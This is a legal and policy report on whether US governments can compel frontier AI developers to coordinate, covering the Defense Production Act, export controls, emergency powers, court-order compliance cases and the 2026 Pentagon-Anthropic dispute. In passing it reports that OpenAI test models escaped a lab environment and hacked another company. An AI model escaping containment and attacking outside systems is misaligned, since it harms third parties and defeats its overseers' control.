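# Whether governments can compel frontier AI companies to coordinate

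## What compelling AI companies to coordinate would mean, and the powers available

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and most are American. Governments can press them by suing, refusing to buy their products, restricting exports, invoking emergency statutes, passing new laws, or threatening any of these. In this report, a lever is any legal or political power a government can use to change what a company does. Most levers work on one company at a time. Compelling coordination is harder because several rivals have to change their behavior together, and American law has few powers designed for that.

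The question became pressing in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They argued that every company and every country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN, 2026). OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work on pacing led by the US government, "alongside other labs". Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools, and Meta declined to comment.

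In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others was giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like employees have. Another was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though Amodei warned that some forms of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. The last was to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

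A company's argument that it cannot slow down alone has some force, but it also serves the company's interests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes at second hand Anthropic's remark that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is without producing the wider deliberation now missing. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives one former employee's impression of Anthropic, where Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team until he resigned. He writes that people who think their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that the bar for any decision that risked falling behind seemed to him disturbingly high. Anthropic's unilateral commitment on evaluators suggests that a developer can accept some burdensome safeguards alone, and that the argument is most credible for large sacrifices,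 such as delaying a major model while competitors carry on.

### Three grades of coordination

The least demanding grade is a parallel duty, which places the same obligation on each company separately and doesn't require them to deal with each other. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, their security and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

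Joint conduct means companies acting together. For example, developers could pool their records of incidents in which models escaped a test environment, or all run the same agreed test for dangerous cyber capabilities before a release. They would have to exchange information, agree on definitions, and trust each other to report honestly.

Under mutual restraint, each company holds back on condition that the others do too. Suppose five developers agree that none will start a training run above a certain size before a certain date. A company gains most from breaking such an agreement when the others keep it, so the agreement depends on someone being able to check compliance. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for this reason.

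These categories are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. If Congress capped the size of every developer's training runs, the cap would be a parallel duty in form, but it might achieve most of what companies want from mutual restraint, because each would know that the same law bound its competitors. This would work only if companies expected real enforcement, and only for those within the reach of US law. A government therefore does not always need to make rivals bargain with one another. However, an order to a single developer may secure full compliance and still leave competitors free to overtake that developer.

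### The levers

The table lists the main American powers. The fines and prison terms for the first three are the statutory criminal maximums for willful violations. Breaches of export and emergency rules can also bring civil fines.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can order | Penalty | One firm or all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA) | President, largely through agencies | Priority for government contracts; allocation of materials; reports | $10,000 and one year in prison | Contract orders: one firm. Reporting rules: all |
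| Export controls | Commerce Department | A license before foreign persons receive a controlled item | $1 million and 20 years in prison; loss of export rights | Letters: one firm. Rules: all |
| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA) | President, after declaring an emergency | A block, ban or condition on dealings with a foreign interest | $1 million and 20 years in prison | Either, for foreign dealings only |
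| Procurement | President and purchasing agencies | Safety terms in contracts; exclusion of a supplier | Loss of federal business | Contract terms: all contractors. Exclusion: one firm |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Audits, security practices, deletion of models | Civil penalties for breaching an FTC order | Usually one firm; information demands can go to several |
| Antitrust enforcement | Justice Department and FTC | An end to an unlawful agreement or merger | Fines; prison for cartel agreements | The firms involved |
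| Court orders | Judges | A specific act, or an end to one | Contempt of court | Parties to the case |
| New legislation | Congress, with the president's signature | Anything the Constitution permits, including licensing | Whatever Congress sets | All firms in a class |

The $10,000 fine under the Defense Production Act (DPA) is too small to deter a frontier developer. The stronger deterrents are the threat of prison for individuals and the government's right to ask a judge for an injunction, because a company that defies an injunction can be held in contempt of court.

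Most of the DPA's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). President Trump nonetheless used the act's financing powers for oil production on 22 October, Reuters reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so his administration evidently treated at least those powers as still in force. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), also from the Congressional Research Service, notes that a few provisions are exempt from the sunset. One of them, Section 708, may be the most interesting part of the act for coordination. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims, which matters because rivals who simply agree among themselves to slow down risk prosecution as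 a cartel.

Section 708 is the only executive power in the table that Congress designed for joint conduct, but participation is voluntary. The other executive powers mostly impose parallel duties or compel a single firm. Legislation can make joint conduct mandatory. In a later passage of his essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. The magazine objects that only wealthy incumbents could bear the burden, so a safety rule would protect Anthropic from newcomers. That is a reason to examine a statute's thresholds closely, but legislation would still cover companies that are unwilling to cooperate.

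Governments can also use political pressure, and can sometimes get results from a power they would struggle to defend in court. In the spring of 2026, when the administration was weighing a mandatory review of new models, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration probably lacked the authority to require one. They proposed that developers volunteer for two or three weeks of government testing before each release. The leading labs already gave the Commerce Department's testing center access to their models, and part of the case for going further was that it offered the best chance of avoiding a mandatory regime.

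### What lawyers expected in 2024

Much of this list comes from *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization. The memo examined whether the executive branch could track and license frontier AI without a new statute. LawAI's short answer was no, but it ranked the partial substitutes and estimated how likely the government was to use each. Two years later, some of those estimates can be compared with what has happened.

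LawAI thought the government would likely use export controls in new ways in the near future. It pointed to the "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, without public rulemaking, that a given transaction now requires a license. Nvidia received one in August 2022 that took effect immediately and covered sales of certain chips to China and Russia. LawAI's forecast held up well when an export-control order led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

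It is less clear whether the DPA forecast was right. LawAI judged further use of the act for AI oversight reasonably likely, but Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, and the following year officials only threatened to use the act against Anthropic. LawAI also considered the public arguments against Biden's reporting duty legally dubious, but conceded that an open-ended duty to report in peacetime was unusual, since past surveys under the same section had each covered an industry at a single point in time. Ball and Frazier read the act more narrowly. In their view, its information powers exist to find weak points in supply chains, and compelled disclosure of a model fits none of its provisions neatly. No court ruled on which reading was correct before the order was rescinded.

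LawAI thought it reasonably likely that the government would use federal funding to promote safe AI development through clauses in procurement contracts. The Pentagon did use its purchasing power against a frontier developer, but it did so by excluding Anthropic as a supplier, which is blunter than a contract clause and affects only one firm.

LawAI is pessimistic about existing law, but *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls reliance on current powers the most effective approach in the near term. The two positions are compatible because CSET is concerned with the safe development and deployment of AI systems in general, for which agencies have many ordinary powers, while LawAI was testing whether those powers together amount to a licensing regime for a few frontier companies.

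### Emergency economic powers

LawAI reports that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) was the sole or primary basis for 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared under the general emergencies statute since 1976. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare an emergency. The president may then investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

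The need for a foreign connection makes this power hard to apply to AI. LawAI suggests that the government could make American labs pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions overseas. The government could hardly use the same power to stop a US company from training a model at home for American customers, unless it could show some foreign interest in the property involved. Congress also exempted "informational materials", and lawyers do not know whether the exemption covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior.

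In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from every trading partner. The Court held, six to three, that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to tax it. The majority did not narrow the other powers listed in the act, and it mentioned blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses. A ban on giving certain foreign customers access to a model would therefore be much easier to defend in court than a levy on AI companies.

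### The general limits on presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Two statutes, including the DPA, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them.

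Lawyers remember the case chiefly for Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has done:

- When the president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization, his power is at its greatest. An order to give priority to a defense contract, issued within the terms of the DPA, belongs here.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president works in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. An order to pause training that rested on no statute might start here.
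- When the president acts against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". Truman's seizure fell into this category, because Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in labor disputes and had declined.

Congress can change which category an order falls into. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would confine the DPA's contract-priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. If the bill became law, a president who used those powers on an AI company without such a declaration would be acting against a limit Congress had just set.

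Most disputes over AI orders will concern Jackson's category of authorized acts, since the government will nearly always claim that some statute covers what it did. Under the major questions doctrine, a rule of interpretation, courts look for clear authorization from Congress when the executive asserts a power of great economic or political significance, and they do not accept vague wording as enough. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers. A president who ordered an industry-wide halt to training based on the DPA's phrase "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" would invite the same objection.

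It is uncertain how much the doctrine would protect a developer. Chief Justice Roberts applied it to the emergency tariffs and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Three other justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. Roberts accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents wide flexibility in many national security matters, and the government would surely describe an AI order as a national security matter. A developer's lawyers would probably do better to argue first that the statute's words do not cover the order, and to use the doctrine as a backup argument.

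Even a properly authorized order can be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement seldom prevents the government from acting. Seizing a data center would clearly be a taking. Forcing a company to disclose its technical secrets might also be one, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. A temporary limit on training would be much harder to call a taking, because courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and owners often lose.

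The First Amendment can bar the government from restricting the publication of software. Courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because source code can be protected speech and the rules were a prior restraint on it. Whether model weights deserve the same protection is unsettled. LawAI notes the argument that weights are purely functional, since they instruct a computer and no human can read them. Current export rules mostly avoid the problem by exempting published material. The constitutional risk is highest for an order that stops a developer from releasing a model openly, and much lower for controls on chips or on proprietary software that the company never meant to publish.

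### Five questions for every case

The cases differ in industry, statute and decade. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Was there legal authority? A company may give way to a threat that no statute supports, so compliance proves nothing about the law.
2. Did the firm comply, and how fast? Litigation can take years, while a frontier model may be obsolete within months.
3. Did the order survive in court? Sometimes nobody sues, and then its legality remains unknown.
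4. Did it reach the firm's rivals? Without this there is obedience by one company and no coordination.
5. How long did the effect last? Biden's reporting duty applied to every developer of sufficiently powerful models, and it ended when the next president rescinded the order.

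## How technology companies have responded to court orders

A court order is the most direct way to compel a specific company, because a judge can tell it what to do and punish it for refusing. But a court can act only when the government or a private plaintiff brings a case, and the case must rest on a statute, contract or other rule that the company has broken or must obey. A judge could not order an AI developer to slow down just because the judge thought the AI race was reckless.

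A judge can issue a preliminary injunction while the case continues if the claim looks strong and money could not repair the harm. The judge may then issue a permanent injunction after judgment. Companies also seek injunctions against governments, as Anthropic did in its 2026 suits against the Pentagon.

A company that loses can appeal, but the order remains in effect unless the company obtains a stay, and the test for one is demanding. To keep an order on hold while it petitions the Supreme Court, a company must show a reasonable probability that four justices will vote to take the case, a significant possibility that the Court will reverse, and likely irreparable harm without the stay.

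A court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order. Civil contempt pressures the company to obey, often through a daily fine that stops when it complies, and can also compensate the other side for its losses. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious penalties, a jury.

### Who an injunction binds

Under the federal rules, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. It would be unfair to bind a company that never appeared in court, because it had no chance to contest the evidence. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". If a judge stopped OpenAI from starting a training run, a cloud provider could not knowingly carry out the run on OpenAI's behalf, but Google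 could still start a larger run of its own.

An order against one company can still benefit others. The injunction that Epic Games won against Apple protects millions of app developers who never sued. Apple objected, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited injunctions that reach beyond the plaintiffs. The appeals court rejected the objection, and the Supreme Court appears to have declined to review it, according to Thubron (2026), in *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*. But that dispute is about who may benefit from an order, whereas a government that wants coordination needs to bind more companies. It would have to sue each of them, as US states did with the main tobacco manufacturers in the 1990s. Rivals pay attention to precedent because it helps them predict how their own case would end, but they can't be held in contempt for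 ignoring an order addressed to another company.

### Yahoo and the daily fine

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the US government require communications companies to help it collect the messages of people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused to comply with the directives it received that year, arguing that they violated its users' Fourth Amendment rights. The government took Yahoo to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, and on 25 April 2008 the court ordered the company to comply.

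Yahoo appealed and asked for a stay, which the court refused. The government then asked the court to hold Yahoo in civil contempt and fine it at least $250,000 a day, with the fine doubling every week. At that rate the total would have passed $1 billion in the tenth week. Yahoo began complying in May and continued its appeal, which it lost in August.

The public learned very little of this at the time. The appeals court published a redacted opinion in 2009 without Yahoo's name, and the government released most of the file only in 2014. So Yahoo gave way without any public pressure, while a serious constitutional argument was still undecided. An escalating fine appears to have been enough to make the company comply, which it did within weeks.

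### OpenAI and the ChatGPT logs

OpenAI's main experience with compulsory orders comes from a copyright case in which The New York Times and other publishers accuse it of training on their work without permission. The orders concern evidence and do not prohibit OpenAI from training or selling a model, but a judge can enforce them by holding a disobedient party in contempt or barring it from using certain evidence.

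In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein immediately rejected the objection, pointing out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

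The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They first asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Five days later OpenAI wrote to ask her to reconsider, saying it knew of no court that had ordered wholesale production of personal information on this scale (letter quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

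Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), Stein reasoned that even logs with none of the publishers' text can show whether ChatGPT competes with their work, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defense. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the limited sample, the removal of identities and the court's confidentiality rules protected those interests well enough.

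In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. The two orders cover 108 million logs in total, nearly as many as the publishers originally requested.

The parties dispute whether OpenAI fully obeyed the preservation order. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied in August that it had neither violated the order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By early November, a year and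 a half into the dispute over logs, the court had not ruled on whether the training was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and no judge in the case had decided whether OpenAI must change how it trains models.

### Apple and the 27% commission

Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, shows how a company can say it is complying with a court order while keeping nearly everything the order was meant to take away. Epic sued in 2020 over Apple's control of payments in iPhone apps and lost most of its claims. But on 10 September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including buttons and links to other payment methods. Stays and appeals delayed the injunction until 17 January 2024.

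Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026) reprints the appeals court's account of how Apple responded to the court order. Apple had considered two plans. The first charged no commission on purchases made through outside links but tightly restricted the links' appearance and placement. The second lifted most of those restrictions and charged a 27% commission. Apple combined the 27% commission with the first plan's restrictions.

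The links were almost worthless to developers, because using one saved them only three percentage points of Apple's ordinary 30% commission, and processing the payment themselves cost more than that. Apple also calculated how many customers would give up partway through an outside purchase, and at what point developers would lose money by offering one. It designed a warning screen for customers who clicked a link, and its staff discussed how to make it "scarier".

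Epic complained in March 2024. The judge held nine days of hearings over the following year and ordered Apple to hand over internal documents. These contradicted Apple's public explanation. For example, Apple had justified the commission with a consultant's report dated January 2024, but it appeared to have chosen the rate in July 2023. On 30 April 2025 the judge held Apple in civil contempt, banned all commissions on outside purchases, and referred the company and one of its officers to prosecutors for a criminal investigation.

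Apple obeyed this second order while appealing. It had collected no commission on outside links since, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026). In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding but reversed the permanent ban on commissions, because a company must be able to end a civil sanction by obeying. The judge could have banned commissions until she approved a reasonable one proposed by Apple, and the appeals court recommended something similar. The Ninth Circuit briefly paused its ruling in April 2026, then lifted the pause. Justice Elena Kagan refused another pause in May, as Mint's *Epic Games lawsuit* (2026) reported.

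The Supreme Court agreed in June to hear the case, and argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. The justices will decide whether a court can hold a company in civil contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction whose text did not ban the company's conduct. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the injunction never mentioned commissions. Apple says contempt requires a clear violation. Epic's brief answers that this standard would produce "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (quoted in Atkins (2026), *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). The Justice Department supports part of Apple's argument but thinks some of the link restrictions justified contempt. Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia support Epic, as do companies including Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam (2026), *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

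Most regulators would probably say Epic has the better practical argument, since nobody drafting an order in 2021 could have listed every fee and warning screen Apple might invent. Apple's concern about notice is still legitimate, because a company facing heavy penalties should be able to tell from the order's text what it must not do.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used but could not unlock it, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that did not yet exist, which would disable the erase function and let the FBI try passcodes quickly by computer.

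The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialed numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needed its help.

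Apple publicly refused on the day of the order and asked the court to withdraw it. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, a small burden for a company of its size. It objected mainly on principle, arguing that Congress had never authorized such an order, that making it write code was compelled speech, and that other governments and prosecutors would soon want the same tool. Apple had previously helped investigators extract data from at least 70 older phones, by the government's count. On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a separate case involving drugs, partly because Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power and had not done so.

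The California court never ruled on Apple's objections. The government asked to postpone the hearing the day before it was due. On 28 March, 41 days after the order, it dropped its demand, saying an outside party had helped it open the phone. Apple never wrote the software, and no appeals court decided whether the government could have made it do so.

### Time from order to compliance

| Dispute | What the court ordered | Time to compliance | Outcome |
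|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2008 | Assist with surveillance | Weeks | Order upheld on appeal |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Write software to help unlock a phone | Never complied | Government withdrew after 41 days |
| Apple and Epic, 2021 onward | Stop prohibiting links to outside payment | Nearly 44 months, about 15 of them after the order took effect | Contempt upheld; Supreme Court argument due in January 2027 |
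| OpenAI, log preservation, 2025 | Keep all ChatGPT logs | Immediate, by OpenAI's account | Publishers allege deletions and seek sanctions |
| OpenAI, log sample, 2025 | Produce 20 million logs | Between two and nine months | District judge upheld the order |

The range for the log sample runs from Stein's ruling in January 2026 to August, when the parties were arguing over whether OpenAI could rely on the sample as evidence.

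These four famous disputes suggest that large technology companies rarely defy a final, specific order outright. They cannot show how often companies obey, because orders that companies follow quietly attract little attention. Yahoo complied while its appeal was pending, and so did Apple after the contempt finding. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It says it preserved the logs while objecting, but it withheld the sample while it contested the order to produce it. That is understandable, because a company that wins its appeal can resume deleting logs but cannot undo their disclosure to its opponents.

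Narrow compliance is the bigger problem when a lot of money is at stake. An order to pause frontier training would threaten far more revenue than a court's rules on payment links. A developer forbidden to start a training run above a certain size might split the work into several smaller runs, or keep training an existing model and call it an update. The court would then need internal documents and technical experts to decide whether this was evasion. In Apple's case, reaching that decision took over a year. If the Supreme Court accepts Apple's argument, any such order will have to address these workarounds in its text.

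Companies plausibly resist orders to build something new most strongly, but the evidence is limited because only the FBI case involved such an order. Apple could argue that the government was conscripting its engineers, and that argument is much weaker against an order to stop doing something. This is a reason to prefer orders that prohibit a training run or a release over orders that require a developer to invent a new safeguard.

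### What two states obtained from OpenAI

Officials can also get enforceable promises without winning a lawsuit, if a company needs something from them. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. After they intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In October 2025, the attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for promises from OpenAI.

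According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, including halting a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

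The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds ways to check on this. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The company must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a move out of California. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. A San Francisco court will settle disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

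If OpenAI abolished the committee's power to halt releases, California could therefore ask a judge to restore it. The attorney general can insist that the committee exists and has the authority described, but the decision to halt a model stays with people on OpenAI's nonprofit board. The memorandum sets no fines for a breach, and receiving notice of a change does not give the attorney general a right to veto it. The memorandum also mentions halting releases but does not explicitly mention halting training. The committee has an effective approval right over the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security", which might cover a training run, but OpenAI has not publicly said how it interprets those words.

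There is some evidence that the committee acts. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested model delays and that its requests for information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony but doubts that the oversight is adequate. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. It is also not publicly known whether the committee heard about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. As of September, OpenAI had not named the second director who must sit only on the nonprofit's board, a step due within a year of the restructuring.

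The state attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to reorganize. The same law gives them no way to seek matching terms from Anthropic, Google or Meta, which have never been charities.

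## The Defense Production Act: reporting duties in 2023 and the threat to Anthropic in 2026

The Defense Production Act (DPA) applies to any company capable of filling an order for national defense, even one that needs nothing from the federal government. In 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to require frontier developers to report on their most powerful models. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use much stronger powers under it to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on the Pentagon's terms.

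### What the act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War. The original act also let the government requisition property, cap prices and wages, and settle labor disputes, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The current act therefore gives the government no general power to seize a developer's models or data centers.

Title VII lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when it needs these to administer the act. The government can also survey an industry to learn whether that industry could support national defense. This power to gather information does not let the government change what a company makes.

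Title I of the act contains the power to compel. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2023) lets the president make companies put defense contracts ahead of their other work, and "require acceptance and performance" of those contracts by anyone he finds capable. He may also "allocate" goods, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense calls for.

Agencies routinely use "rated" orders to put defense work first. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Government’s Power to Direct Priority of Deliveries* (2021) explains that a company must accept these orders, with certain exceptions, and give them priority over commercial orders. A rated order to an AI developer would give the Pentagon priority access to the same model that everyone else uses. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls the authority to prioritize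 orders well established. The powers to force a company into a new contract and to allocate goods are largely untested.

The Commerce Department's regulations allow a company to reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Commerce can override these exceptions with special directives, which outrank rated orders and can compel a supplier to accept one, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001). If a developer relied on either exception, the Pentagon would need Commerce's help to make it accept the order.

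A willful violation of either title carries a maximum criminal penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The act also protects a supplier from liability for damages if filling a rated order makes it deliver late to other customers. A developer therefore could not easily argue that serving the Pentagon first would expose it to lawsuits from its commercial customers.

### The reporting duty of 2023

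Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, it required developers to report on the training, security and red-teaming of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold above the public estimates for every model then available. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters.

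The administration began applying the duty about three months later (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But the duty gave officials no power to block a release. It also did not require a common standard for the tests, so two developers could both comply and submit results that officials couldn't compare. The companies had committed to a set of test categories, but a government standards institute was still due to write a uniform framework.

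The companies' filings do not appear to have become public, so outsiders cannot judge how candid or useful they were. Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. No developer had challenged the reporting duty in court.

Rozenshtein notes that Republicans had attacked even Biden's modest use of the act as "overreach". He also thinks that use made it harder for a company to claim later that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, although a duty to report does little to settle whether Title I can force a company to sell.

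### The dispute of February 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon originally accepted those terms.

These restrictions were narrow. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) point out in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and praised the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. Anthropic had also built Claude Gov, a version tuned for national security work with fewer restrictions than the civilian model.

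In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum required that, within 180 days, every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use". By late February, other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed for classified work as well, but Anthropic had not accepted the terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, 24 February. AP reported that he gave Anthropic until Friday to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its contract. Defense officials added that they might designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the DPA. The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Its dispute with Anthropic was over who sets the limits, and it had a serious argument that a supplier should not. Congress, the courts and the chain of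 command are supposed to hold the military to account, and a supplier's contract is an odd substitute for them. On weapons, Amodei answered that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

On Thursday the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, set the deadline at 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February. If Anthropic did not cooperate by then, he wrote, the Pentagon would end the partnership and deem the company a supply-chain risk. He did not mention the DPA. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, and on Friday the Pentagon moved to exclude it from military procurement. The government never issued a DPA order, so no court had to decide whether one would have been lawful.

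Officials do not appear to have explained why they dropped the DPA threat. Several commentators noticed that the two threats contradicted each other, since a DPA order would have implied that the military needed Claude and the supply-chain designation implied that it was safer without it. The government could have argued that Claude was valuable but Anthropic was unreliable, though defending both measures in court at once would have been awkward. Ending a contract was also much less risky than compelling one. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it, which judges can sometimes do within days.

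James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has observed that potential authority can give the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation, but it did not in this case. The episode is weak evidence about the DPA in particular, because Hegseth made three threats together and withdrew the DPA threat before the deadline. But it shows that a frontier developer may refuse a federal demand when complying would mean abandoning a principle it has defended in public.

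### The same model on new terms

The Pentagon most likely wanted the existing Claude without the contract's two restrictions. The legal dispute would have been about whether those restrictions were part of the product.

The government could have argued that the Pentagon was ordering an existing product on different terms, since Claude has the same weights and capabilities whatever the contract says. The allocation power also expressly mentions "conditions". Anthropic could have replied that it sells a service governed by a usage policy and offers no customer Claude without those two limits, so the Pentagon was ordering something Anthropic did not supply.

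Bullock told Rozenshtein's readers that neither argument was "a slam dunk", which suggests a close case. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government. Claude Gov also helps the government's case slightly, because it shows that Anthropic already changed its terms for different customers without treating the result as a wholly different business. But Anthropic kept the two restrictions even for government customers, which supports a claim that they were among its regular terms of sale.

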